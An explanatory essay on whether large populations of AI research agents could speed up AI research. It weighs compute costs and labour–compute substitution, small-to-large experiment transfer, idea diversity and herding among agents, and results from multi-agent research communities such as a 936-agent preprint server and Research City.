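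| Chips each agent keeps busy | Chip cost per agent per day | Chip cost of 10,000 agents per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | $219 million |
| 8 | $480 | $1.75 billion |
| 100 | $6,000 | $21.9 billion |
| 1,000 | $60,000 | $219 billion |

In the last row, the agents would need ten million chips, and a year of experiments would cost about as much as Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. Yet an experiment that uses a thousand chips for a day is small compared with the largest training runs.

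Running the agents can add very little to the cost of the experiments. Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026), in *ComputeWise*, describe a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose among nine optimisers for training a language model. The text the model read and wrote cost about $2, while the four chips it held for 19 hours cost about $520. That is nearly $7 per chip-hour, and at that price every figure in the table would be almost three times as high.

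A company can have far more agents than experiments to give them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, once agents reach expert level at today's running costs. Suppose such a company also sets aside 500,000 chips for experiments. Ten thousand agents would get 50 chips each, but a million agents would have only one chip for every two of them.

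The company could not free many chips for experiments by taking them from its other research, either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of released models. Giving up those final runs would have increased experiment compute by only about a ninth.

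### Can more labour make up for scarce compute?

A laboratory that is short of chips can have its agents plan experiments more carefully, study old results more closely, or sometimes work out the answer without running anything. If this works well, labour and compute are substitutes. If every new idea still needs its own training run, they are complements, and extra agents mostly wait for chips.

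Economists describe both cases with one formula:

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and a is the weight on compute. The number ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually convert it to the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, the results are:

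| Elasticity | ρ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 0 | 32 times | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 266 times | none |

At an elasticity of 0.5, multiplying labour by a thousand only doubles research effort, and multiplying it by a million would do no more. The second row is close to an estimate for US manufacturing, which forecasters have used for AI research because they had no better estimate.

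Progress speeds up by less than these increases in effort. If λ is 0.5, the 266-fold increase makes progress about 16 times as fast, the 32-fold increase about six times, and the doubling about 1.4 times.

Giving labour and compute equal weight is also a guess. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending goes on compute. If compute has a weight of two-thirds and the elasticity is 1, a thousandfold rise in labour multiplies effort by 10 instead of 32. That weight also cuts their estimates of λ ÷ β to a third. This ratio determines whether AI's improvement of itself speeds up, and all the estimates then fall below 1, so the feedback would fade.

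### What the companies' own spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity is above 1 if a company raises its compute per employee by more than 1% for each 1% fall in the price of compute relative to labour. The estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

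Whitfill and Wu then estimated a second version of the model, which replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, measured as research compute divided by training compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

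The two versions give different results because the first uses the price of a unit of compute and the second uses the price of a full-sized experiment. If chip time becomes ten times cheaper but the largest model needs a hundred times as much of it, a unit of compute costs a tenth as much while a full-sized experiment costs ten times as much. Meanwhile, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the first version, they were switching to something that had become cheaper, as they would if it could replace labour. In the second, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, which suggests they could not do without it.

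Neither estimate is reliable. Both use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, although the second version is supposed to measure how much that number matters. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the first estimate to 1.49, and pricing compute another way lowers it to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements.

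Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, also find the evidence on compute "mixed". They say the outcome depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

### What researchers expected

The five AI researchers whom Forethought interviewed guessed that 900 times as much mental labour would make progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. With equal weights, and ignoring duplicated work, that range corresponds to elasticities of substitution between compute and labour from 0.5 to 0.93, so the two are complements even at the optimistic end, though only mildly. One of the five said that experiments were already waiting for chips. The interviews took place in March 2024, when agents could do far less, and the interviewers found all five through their own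 professional networks.

A later research note, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), is more optimistic, arguing that elasticity estimates from the wider economy make compute look like a tighter limit than it is. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter and faster. The estimated elasticity rises over longer periods, as businesses reorganise to use whatever they have most of.

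The note puts ρ for AI research between −0.2 and 0, mainly because lower values imply limits on the speedup that seem implausibly low. If ρ were −0.4, for example, even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could not make progress six times as fast. This argument relies on intuition, but the intuition comes from specific ways of saving compute, and there is now some evidence on how much they save.

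### Getting more out of the same chips

Agents can make limited computing power go further by choosing better experiments. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the best model reached the same score as the best experts with less than half the chip time. They warn that this is not the same as having twice as many chips. Their models ran one experiment at a time on one chip, whereas a larger cluster allows more experiments in each round but not more rounds in which to learn from the results.

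Agents can also save computing power by stopping hopeless runs early. In an optimiser task described by Pakhomov and colleagues, each of nine candidates had to train fast enough and beat a baseline. Within half an hour, it was clear that eight of them could not pass. A careful engineer would have dropped those eight and finished in four hours. Opus 5.5 trained all nine to the end, 50 runs in total, and took 19 hours to reach the right answer. Its chips were busy 93% of the time, so the usual measure of efficiency would not have revealed the waste.

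Across nine such tasks, eight models spent 52% of their chip time on work needed for the answer and 22% on unnecessary work. The chips sat idle for the remaining 26%. Telling the agents to keep every chip busy made them do more unnecessary work. Software removed more than 80% of the extra time by making the agent write down in advance which early results would make other runs pointless, and then stopping those runs automatically.

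Pakhomov and colleagues deliberately kept tasks on which agents waste time, so these percentages probably overstate the waste in ordinary research. They also used simulated chips that replayed recorded training runs. In *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), a separate system that ran real experiments, stopping runs early allowed about 1.35 times as many experiments per chip-hour. People also waste chip time. In a 2019 study of a company's computing cluster, successful jobs used an average of 62% of their chip time after coming within 0.1% of their best result.

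Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much compute better experimental design and fewer bugs would save. One expected large savings if "bugs" included experiments that answer the wrong question. Ordinary coding errors waste less compute than one might think, because researchers usually find them in small trials before starting a large run.

These savings help but are limited. If only 52% of chip time is useful, eliminating all the waste roughly doubles the useful compute. Combining that with the best model's choice of experiments might raise the gain to about fourfold, or less, since stopping bad runs early counts towards both savings. At an elasticity of 0.5, fourfold compute raises the limit on research effort from 2 times to 8 times, which is still far below a thousand.

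Compute isn't the main problem for some of today's agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that moving OpenAI's Codex agent from older chips to eight H100s did not improve its papers. Their average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Faster chips didn't help because the agent's weakness was in designing experiments.

### Do small experiments predict large ones?

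The laboratory could save much more if agents can learn what they need from small experiments. Suppose 10,000 agents each test an idea on one chip for a day, which costs $600,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. The laboratory then tests the best 100 ideas on 100 chips each, and the single best on 10,000 chips. Each of these stages also costs $600,000, so the whole process costs $1.8 million and includes a fairly large experiment. Repeating it every day would cost about $660 million a year.

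This only works if the small tests rank the ideas in roughly the right order. Small tests are most reliable for predicting the error a large model will make on new text after its initial training. That error falls along a smooth curve as the model and its training text grow, so developers can fit the curve to small models and extend it to a large one. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes many successes of this kind, but warns that small experiments alone cannot show whether their results will carry over, so somebody has to train a larger model to find out.

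Researchers can also make small tests more informative. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 training runs to test whether recipes for training data rank in the same order on small models as on large ones. With standard settings, the rank correlation was below 0.75, where 1 means an identical order. Training the small models with a much lower learning rate raised it above 0.92. This change required no extra computing power, and agents might find others like it.

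Sometimes the ranking of two options reverses with a small change in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how often to repeat a limited amount of text during training. On text derived from Wikipedia, a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions than with 24, but a model with 80 million did better with 24. More measurements at the smaller size would only have confirmed that 36 was better there. Thousands of agents running thousands of small experiments could likewise become confident in conclusions that are wrong for larger models.

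Optimisers pose a similar problem, which matters because agents have done much of their scored work on them. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimisers and finds that the best one's advantage over the standard one shrinks as models grow, to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) reports that rankings also change with the length of training, so a short run can mislead even when the small model behaves like the large one.

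### How agents' discoveries hold up in longer runs

In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested this on programs that agents had developed using ten-minute training runs. They retrained six of these programs, along with the original, for an hour. After 30 minutes, one of the six reached the quality that the original reached after about 48 minutes, and it used 43% less text to get there. It stayed ahead until about the 51st minute and then fell behind. The agents had tuned its learning rate schedule for a short run, so the rate had dropped almost to zero by the 27th minute.

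The ideas in the programs carried over to longer training better than the programs themselves. Chen and colleagues gave an agent a library of the discoveries and let it select, adapt and combine them in a new search with hour-long runs. The resulting model had an error of 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for the original at the same size. So small experiments produced useful ideas, but making them work at the larger scale required further experiments at that scale. Six times the training time is also a modest increase. Moving to a production model is a much larger step, and the label-correcting method from Anthropic's nine agents failed to carry over to one.

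Improvements to the agents' own software may carry over more easily from cheap models to stronger ones. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a research agent that repeatedly rewrote its own program while running on a cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash. The final program also helped two stronger models. On one benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash with the new program beat Fable 5 with the old one. On a second benchmark, the gains were smaller, and Fable 5's score barely changed.

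### Discoveries that need scale

One of Forethought's interviewees gave training on human feedback as an example of an idea that may work only in large models. It works for GPT-3 and GPT-4, but it might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2 at all.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such effects in the history of language models. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from changes whose benefit grows with compute, mainly the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the older design to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

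An eightfold gain is hard to miss, so agents working with small models would probably have noticed the transformer, even if they underrated it. A second change, to the rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more training text, would have been much harder to spot. The rule published in 2020 favoured the larger model, but a 2022 study found that the two should grow together. The two rules perform similarly at the scales of the original experiments and differ only at larger scales. Later work traced the original mistake partly to the small size of the models used. The exact shares are uncertain because they are extrapolated from networks with fewer than 30 million parameters.

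Forethought's research note replies that for ten years the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers have been able to run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it did not. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues weaken this argument. If an existing idea becomes more valuable with every increase in compute, measured progress can continue without many new ideas. That progress would slow if a company multiplied its agents but kept the same chips.

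Better evidence would have to come from experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. They also suggest testing how well algorithms from small runs work in large ones, though only a few companies have enough chips to do this at the largest scale. The budget experiment is expensive with human teams, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI labour could replace them. A laboratory could give identical groups of agents different numbers of chips, give groups of different sizes the same number, and see whether chips or group size makes more difference.

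## Do many agents pursue different ideas?

A factory that doubles its workers, land and machines can at least double its output by doing everything twice, but doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice as much useful output. Trammell points out that two copies of a paper describing a new algorithm are worth no more than one. Repeating an experiment can be a useful check, but a few repeats are usually enough, and a company with a thousand agents could easily end up with hundreds.

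If 1,000 agents choose ideas independently, and each has an 80% chance of picking the same obvious one, about 800 of them will do the same work. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of picking some unusual idea, there is less than a 10% chance that any of them tries it. A larger population would eventually reach the rare ideas, but about 80% of its agents would still be duplicating the common one.

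### Why copies of a model think alike

People come up with different ideas partly because each of them knows a small, unusual part of what humanity knows. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give the example of a birdwatcher trying to invent a fitness product, who might think of an app that plans hikes around bird migrations. A language model has also learned about birdwatching, but its training merges the knowledge of millions of writers into a single set of probabilities. Further training then pushes it towards the answers that human raters prefer on average. All copies of the model draw their ideas from the same probabilities, so they often repeat the most likely ones. Making the model's choice of words more random did not make its ideas as diverse as people's.

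Ideas also become less varied over a single session, because each new idea depends on the text so far. If a model's first product is a device that tracks exercise, many of the next ones will probably track something too. Deng and colleagues call this fixation, and it also affects people.

Research agents behave in much the same way. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent several days fine-tuning a language model and had 447 datasets to choose from. Within an hour, all four had picked the same one as their main source of training examples, and none ever ran a controlled comparison with another dataset. Together they looked at only 43 datasets. The team later trained separate lines of models on other data to get more variety, but these scored lower and the agents dropped them. By the fourth day, all four agents were refining one model.

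### How repetitive are the ideas?

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) used a language model to generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. A program counted an idea as a duplicate if its similarity in meaning to any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Only about 200 of the 4,000, or 5%, were not duplicates. Each new batch contained a smaller share of new ideas, so generating more would have added little. Expert reviewers still rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, at 5.6 out of 10 compared with 4.8, though an idea can seem original to a reviewer who hasn't seen the many others like it.

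Later models still favour certain kinds of ideas. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, collected 11,683 scientific papers and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked each for a new idea. Depending on the model, between 47% and 64% of the proposals were attempts to connect separate strands of research, compared with 12% of the human papers. The prompt may explain part of the difference, because it included an instruction to look for gaps across the earlier papers.

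*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) found a smaller gap. It analysed 219,655 ideas from five agent designs and five models in 155 research areas. Two AI ideas in the same area were on average 0.554 apart in meaning, 7.5% less than the 0.599 between two human papers. With GPT-5.4, by far the most capable of the five models, the shortfall was 11%, so a better model did not bring more variety. Even so, this is far from the 2024 system's 95% duplicates. One likely reason is that these agents started from many different sets of papers, while the 2024 system kept producing ideas on the same topic.

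These measures of similarity are rough because they respond to wording as well as meaning. Deng and colleagues report that two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37 for similarity, while a model's proposals for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71. Studies that use these measures may therefore exaggerate how much AI ideas repeat each other.

The same problem affects the best-known evidence that models from different companies think alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. In 79% of cases, the answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objected that answers to the same request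 will look alike whatever they say. In its tests, even answers that expressed different ideas had a similarity above 0.8 in 20% to 32% of pairs. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the objection explains only part of the similarity. Neither study collected human answers for comparison.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Dozens of other comparisons appeared occasionally, and different prompts made the answers more varied. So the models can produce unusual ideas, but they rarely do unless asked.

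### Nine agents with directions and nine without

Wen and colleagues tested whether assigning directions to agents affects their research. They had two teams of nine agents work on training a strong model with a weak teacher. Each agent in one team started with its own broad research direction, while the other team's agents received none.

To track the variety of ideas, Claude sorted each proposal into one of eleven families. These included self-training (in which a model learns from its own answers), data filtering, and a family for anything that fitted nowhere else. At each step, the researchers calculated the Shannon entropy of the team's choices:

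H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i, and the sum runs over all the families in use. If nine agents work in nine different families, each share is 1/9 and the entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If seven agents work in one family and two in another, it is

−(7/9) log₂ (7/9) − (2/9) log₂ (2/9) = 0.28 + 0.48 = 0.76 bits

If all nine work in the same family, the entropy is zero. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of families, which is how many equally common families would have the same entropy. The seven-and-two team has an effective number of 1.7, compared with 2 for an even split between two families. Chen, Zhao and Cohan sorted the reasons given for doing a study into seven kinds and applied the same measure. The effective number of kinds was about six for the human papers and three or four for the models' ideas.

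The agents without directions soon converged on a few families of ideas, especially self-training, and the entropy of their ideas collapsed. The agents with directions kept pursuing varied ideas, improved faster and finished with a higher score. A team with directions closed 0.97 of the gap.

This is one comparison between two teams, and the directions may have helped by giving the agents useful hints as well as by spreading them out. A third team whose nine agents all started with the same good direction would help separate the two effects. The eleven families are also broad, so two agents in the same family could still run quite different experiments.

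*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a later Anthropic study of ten alignment failures, found no such benefit. Five agents worked on each failure. Entropy stayed roughly flat, declining slightly, while the scores kept rising. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already prominent in the literature. Starting five agents from five different human ideas did not improve the results.

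The two studies may differ because the literature already contained good approaches to some of these failures, so the agents lost little by all following them. The known methods for the weak-to-strong problem worked poorly, so there was much more to gain from trying others. The agents in the later study also switched together to a different training method on two of the failures, once it performed better. A research field should eventually converge on a good method, but the danger is that it does so before anyone has properly tried the alternatives.

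### When every agent sees every result

Sharing results can cause this kind of early convergence. Asaria and colleagues warn that communities whose members share every result immediately tend to converge early, sometimes on the wrong answer. They draw on work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, who studied the problem in models of scientific communities.

Suppose a new method succeeds 60% of the time and the standard method 50%. If one group tries the new method ten times, there is a 17% chance that it succeeds four times or fewer and looks worse than the standard method. If every other group hears about this at once and gives up on the new method, nobody will collect the evidence that could correct the mistake. If five groups each run ten trials before they share results, the chance that all five get such a poor result is only about one in 8,000. But when the method does look good, the delay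 means that other groups find out later.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that, in controlled trials connected with a community of 936 research agents, seeing each other's scores made agents crowd around an early leader instead of exploring. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a similar effect outside research. Agents chose among 48 songs while seeing how many earlier agents had recommended each one. Separate groups ended up with different favourites from the same list, so a song's popularity depended partly on luck.

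Letting agents read each other's full solutions can be just as harmful. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) tested teams of models on 11 optimisation tasks. After the agents read each other's complete answers, the average distance between their solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229, mostly within one round. Sharing tended to improve the results of teams whose agents all used the same model but worsen those of mixed teams, which had more variety to lose. The paper suggests that agents could share less, such as only their scores or the reasons an attempt failed, but it does not test this. The trials that Maier describes suggest that scores alone can be enough to make many agents rush to the same idea.

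Yet agents also benefit from each other's work. Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing findings: a database that agents could search by keyword, a more flexible remote tool for searching it, and a copy of every finding in each agent's own sandbox. The local copies worked best, because agents could browse them and come across things they would not have known to search for. This result comes from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale. In the later Anthropic study, agents fixed 23.3% of the sycophancy problem with a shared forum and 17.1% without it, although each condition had only one run.

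In *CORAL* (2026), four agents worked on speeding up low-level computer code, and 66% of their new records built on another agent's attempt. They still kept some variety, with two agents sharing 43% of their combined strategy terms on average. *Agora* (2026), which gave agents a shared record of 1,703 contributions, had more mixed results. Of the 232 contributions that set a new best score, 194 drew follow-up work from another account within six hours. But the record as a whole formed a narrow chain of successive leaders, surrounded by short, abandoned branches.

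Agents can duplicate each other's work even when they share what they have finished. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that each built the same two features within 13 minutes, although they shared notes and a log of attempts. They began the first feature before either could see the other's attempt. Before the second, one agent wrote a note claiming the task, but the other would have seen the claim only if it had reread that note.

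These results are compatible if agents benefit from independence early and from sharing later. Anthropic's team with assigned directions also had a shared forum.

### How to keep agents different

A person can easily write nine research directions, but writing a thousand good ones takes much more work and a good deal of research taste. So far, models have been poor substitutes for people at this. The ideas that Claude wrote in advance for Wen and colleagues clustered around self-training, and further rounds of sampling and debate reduced the clustering but didn't eliminate it.

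A laboratory can instead keep steering agents toward different ideas as they work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner added a judge that rejected unoriginal proposals. On sycophancy, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for human ideas, and its test results were at least as good as before. However, it did worse in a separate audit of the model's behaviour, while the novel method for power-seeking did much better in its audit. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) covers 10,000 experiments, in which entropy, a measure of diversity, fell from about 2.8 to 0.8 as the agents settled on one pretrained model. It rose to 3.8 after their instructions forced them to explore again. The cause of these changes is not certain, because a software bug affected the campaign and most records do not reliably identify the agent.

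Mixing model families is simple but may not help much. In Ann and colleagues' tests, every team using only one model scored zero on at least one task, and the mixed team never did. But almost all of the measured advantage of mixed teams came from one task, and the tests used models from 2024 and 2025. In Tang and Yang's study, the average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, only slightly more than the 0.554 for AI ideas overall and below the 0.599 for human ideas.

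In addition to the skeptics, Asaria and colleagues assign some agents to be "mavericks", who propose risky work, and others to be "followers", who extend promising results. The proportions of these roles are first guesses. When the human in charge asked for better ways to train language models, the society's laboratories still converged on one topic, growing large models from small ones. The society also holds conferences at intervals, so that groups have time to test different approaches before everyone sees which is ahead, but nobody yet knows how long those intervals should be.

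Roles may work better if they are more varied. Deng and colleagues told GPT-4o to take on ordinary people's perspectives, such as that of a college student who loves Zumba. These personas worked better than famous innovators like Steve Jobs, whom the model probably associates with similar ideas. They made sessions differ more from each other but worsened fixation within each one. Having the model draft short titles and revise them to be more distinct reduced the fixation, and with both techniques its ideas were more diverse than people's. This also held for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The ideas were for fitness products, though, and an agent that has to get an experiment to work may soon return to the obvious methods.

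Giving a model a persona only changes which part of its knowledge it draws on. Trammell expects larger gains in diversity from changing the models themselves. He argues that even if every copy of a model were as smart as Einstein, they would share the same biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers can alter a neural network far more easily than anyone can alter a brain. Trammell thinks that with enough investment in fine-tuning, and in models that keep learning as they work, teams of agents should eventually become more diverse than human teams of the same size. Models from different companies are trained separately but still give similar answers, possibly because they learn from much the same data. The agents would therefore probably need very different data or experience. A company would then have to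 pay to train each variant, which would reduce the advantage of copying a researcher for almost nothing.

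## What have large groups of agents produced?

Agents can already write research papers in bulk. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports that FARS, a system with separate agents for ideas, planning, experiments and writing, produced 166 papers in 417 hours for $186,000, or one paper every two and a half hours at about $1,120 each. The number of papers is a poor guide to whether agents could replace a research community, because a field advances only when later researchers can use what earlier ones found. A few recent trials are more informative because their agents could read, criticise and extend each other's work.

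### A preprint server for 936 agents

The closest test so far of an AI research community is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a study released in November 2026. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the company alphaXiv led it, with colleagues at MIT, Stanford, ETH Zurich and many other institutions. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a chat workspace and a preprint server, a site for posting papers before journals review them. According to Maier, the project grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. People ran the laboratories, supplied the hardware, and set the budgets and topics, but they were supposed to leave the coding, debugging and editing to the agents.

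The agents wrote 936 studies, each with its code and data, and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. They also reviewed each other's work and founded a journal. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the experiments trained or examined open models with up to 14 billion parameters. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the files they came from. The ledger guards against the mismatched numbers that spoiled many submissions in *Into the Unknown*.

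The agents had some habits that human fields find hard to keep up. Nearly a third of the first laboratory's 62 agents openly corrected one of their own claims before their studies came out, often within hours of posting it. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported that their main hypothesis held up. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, the agents cited both equally often. Publishing failures is an advantage because the community can then avoid repeating them.

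Ahmad and his colleagues then compared agent studies with 202 matched human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the full texts on a 10-point scale, without seeing who had written them:

| Quality | Agents' score minus people's |
|---|---|
| Calibration (claiming no more than the evidence supports) | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
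| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which followed a structured procedure for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human papers, but the difference was not significant. So the procedure probably mattered more than the size of the population. Other laboratories could copy the procedure, but replication is the easiest kind of research to do rigorously and leaves the least room for originality.

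The choice of raters also calls for caution, because a model that reads only the text can't tell whether the code works and may prefer prose that resembles its own. The researchers tested 21 set-ups of text-only AI judges, and all of them failed a basic test involving scrambled text.

The high ratings for calibration are also hard to reconcile with how the agents wrote about null results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, the agents treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. An experiment that is too small to detect a real effect will also produce a null result. The alarm agent in the shadow evaluations made a similar mistake. People make it too, so the agents could still be better calibrated than the human researchers, but the ratings are weak evidence that they are.

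### New ideas in continual learning

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents introduced far fewer new concepts than people did. A gap of 0.39 points on a 10-point scale is weak evidence for this. The stronger evidence comes from continual learning, the agents' most popular subject, where the researchers compared 125 agent studies with 166 papers accepted at major conferences in 2025 and 2026.

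Ninety percent of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. The human papers also more often proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing method they tested against (76% compared with 11%). Most of the agents diagnosed a problem in a test environment they had built and proposed no solution. Maier notes that when agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field could use.

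The comparison favors the human papers, because conferences select papers partly for novelty and successful results, while the agents' studies were not selected this way. But if conferences accept 32% of submissions, as ICLR did in 2025, and no rejected paper contains anything new or beats an existing method, 29% of all submissions would still introduce something new and 24% would beat the strongest method, both more than the agents managed. That assumption greatly understates the rejected papers. On the other hand, people abandon many projects before submitting anything, and the human figures leave out those failures.

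The rewards also differed. An agent earned full credit for showing that an idea had failed, while a human researcher with the same result might never have written it up. Some of the gap therefore reflects what each community rewarded. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the gap is so large and agents in other studies rarely invented anything.

### Did the studies build on each other?

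Long chains of citations, in which each study cites an earlier one, suggest that later results built on earlier ones. In the agents' community, the chains were no longer than a random baseline would predict.

The comparison with chance is necessary because even random citations form long chains. Suppose 936 studies each cite one earlier study at random. The average study would be at the end of a chain of about six citations, even though nobody judged which studies were worth extending. If agents had been advancing lines of work, each would have tended to cite the latest result in its line, and the chains would have been longer.

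This is the most direct evidence so far on whether a population of agents makes cumulative progress, and it is discouraging but not conclusive. Twelve weeks is very short for a research field, and the community reached its full size only in the last of its three stages. An agent can also reuse another's code without citing it.

Agents do build on each other's work when they have a score to improve. In *CORAL*, two-thirds of the new records started from another agent's attempt. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) had already tested a small version of the shared server, and agents that could read one another's reports did better than isolated ones. A score identifies the best result to start from. Without one, an agent has to judge which of several hundred studies deserves a follow-up, which takes research taste. The agents without a score also gave each other little to build on, since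 a diagnosis made in a homemade test environment is much harder to reuse than a method.

Some designers are trying to make lines of research last longer. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a system in which six agents work at a time. When one leaves, its replacement can inherit its name, private notes and research identity. Newcomers can't see the shared findings for their first 20 turns, which gives them a chance to develop their own ideas.

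### Research City

Asaria and colleagues organised a larger population around a shared budget. Their system, Research City, pays for research much as a funding agency does:

1. The human mayor issues a call, which states a topic, a budget and a time limit, and sends it to some or all of the laboratories.
2. Each principal investigator in those laboratories, a long-lived agent with its own research style and record, writes a proposal or declines. To decline, it must argue in writing against doing the work.
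3. Three AI judges score every proposal separately. One considers whether the method would support the claim, one whether the work is worth its cost, and one whether it is a bold bet worth taking.
4. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants of computing credit, up to the limit of the call's budget.
5. Each funded investigator directs a group of agents through the project and files a report that traces every number to its source.

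Nobody has to intervene between the opening of a call and the first reports.

The "ten thousand researchers" include every agent that has done research in the system. Only a few hundred of them are principal investigators, which write proposals and build reputations. The rest work under an investigator in groups of around a hundred. By October 2026 the laboratories had filed about 150 proposals, and a few tens of these had become projects, which is closer to the output of a university department than of a field.

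The funding process has had some early problems. On a 100-point scale, the boldness judge gave scores about twelve points lower than the other two judges. Either few of the proposals were bold or the judge is too strict, and Asaria and colleagues plan to find out which by rescoring the same proposals with a modified judge. One small call for proposals also attracted nearly a hundred. People write fewer because each one takes them weeks, but an agent can write one for almost nothing, so the designers may have to charge for applications or limit their number.

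The city's laboratories converged on growing large language models from smaller ones, and the city's main result is on this topic. One laboratory measured a small gain but could not settle whether to count the compute used to train the small model. It also could not tell whether the gain came from knowledge carried over from the small model or from the altered training schedule.

After a later call, a laboratory with no stake in that result proposed to rebuild the whole training process and count the compute used to train the small model as part of the large model's total. Its grown model had 17% lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, than a model trained from scratch with the same total compute. This is equivalent to reaching the same quality with about 30% less compute. If the technique worked as well on a $100 million training run, it would save $30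 million.

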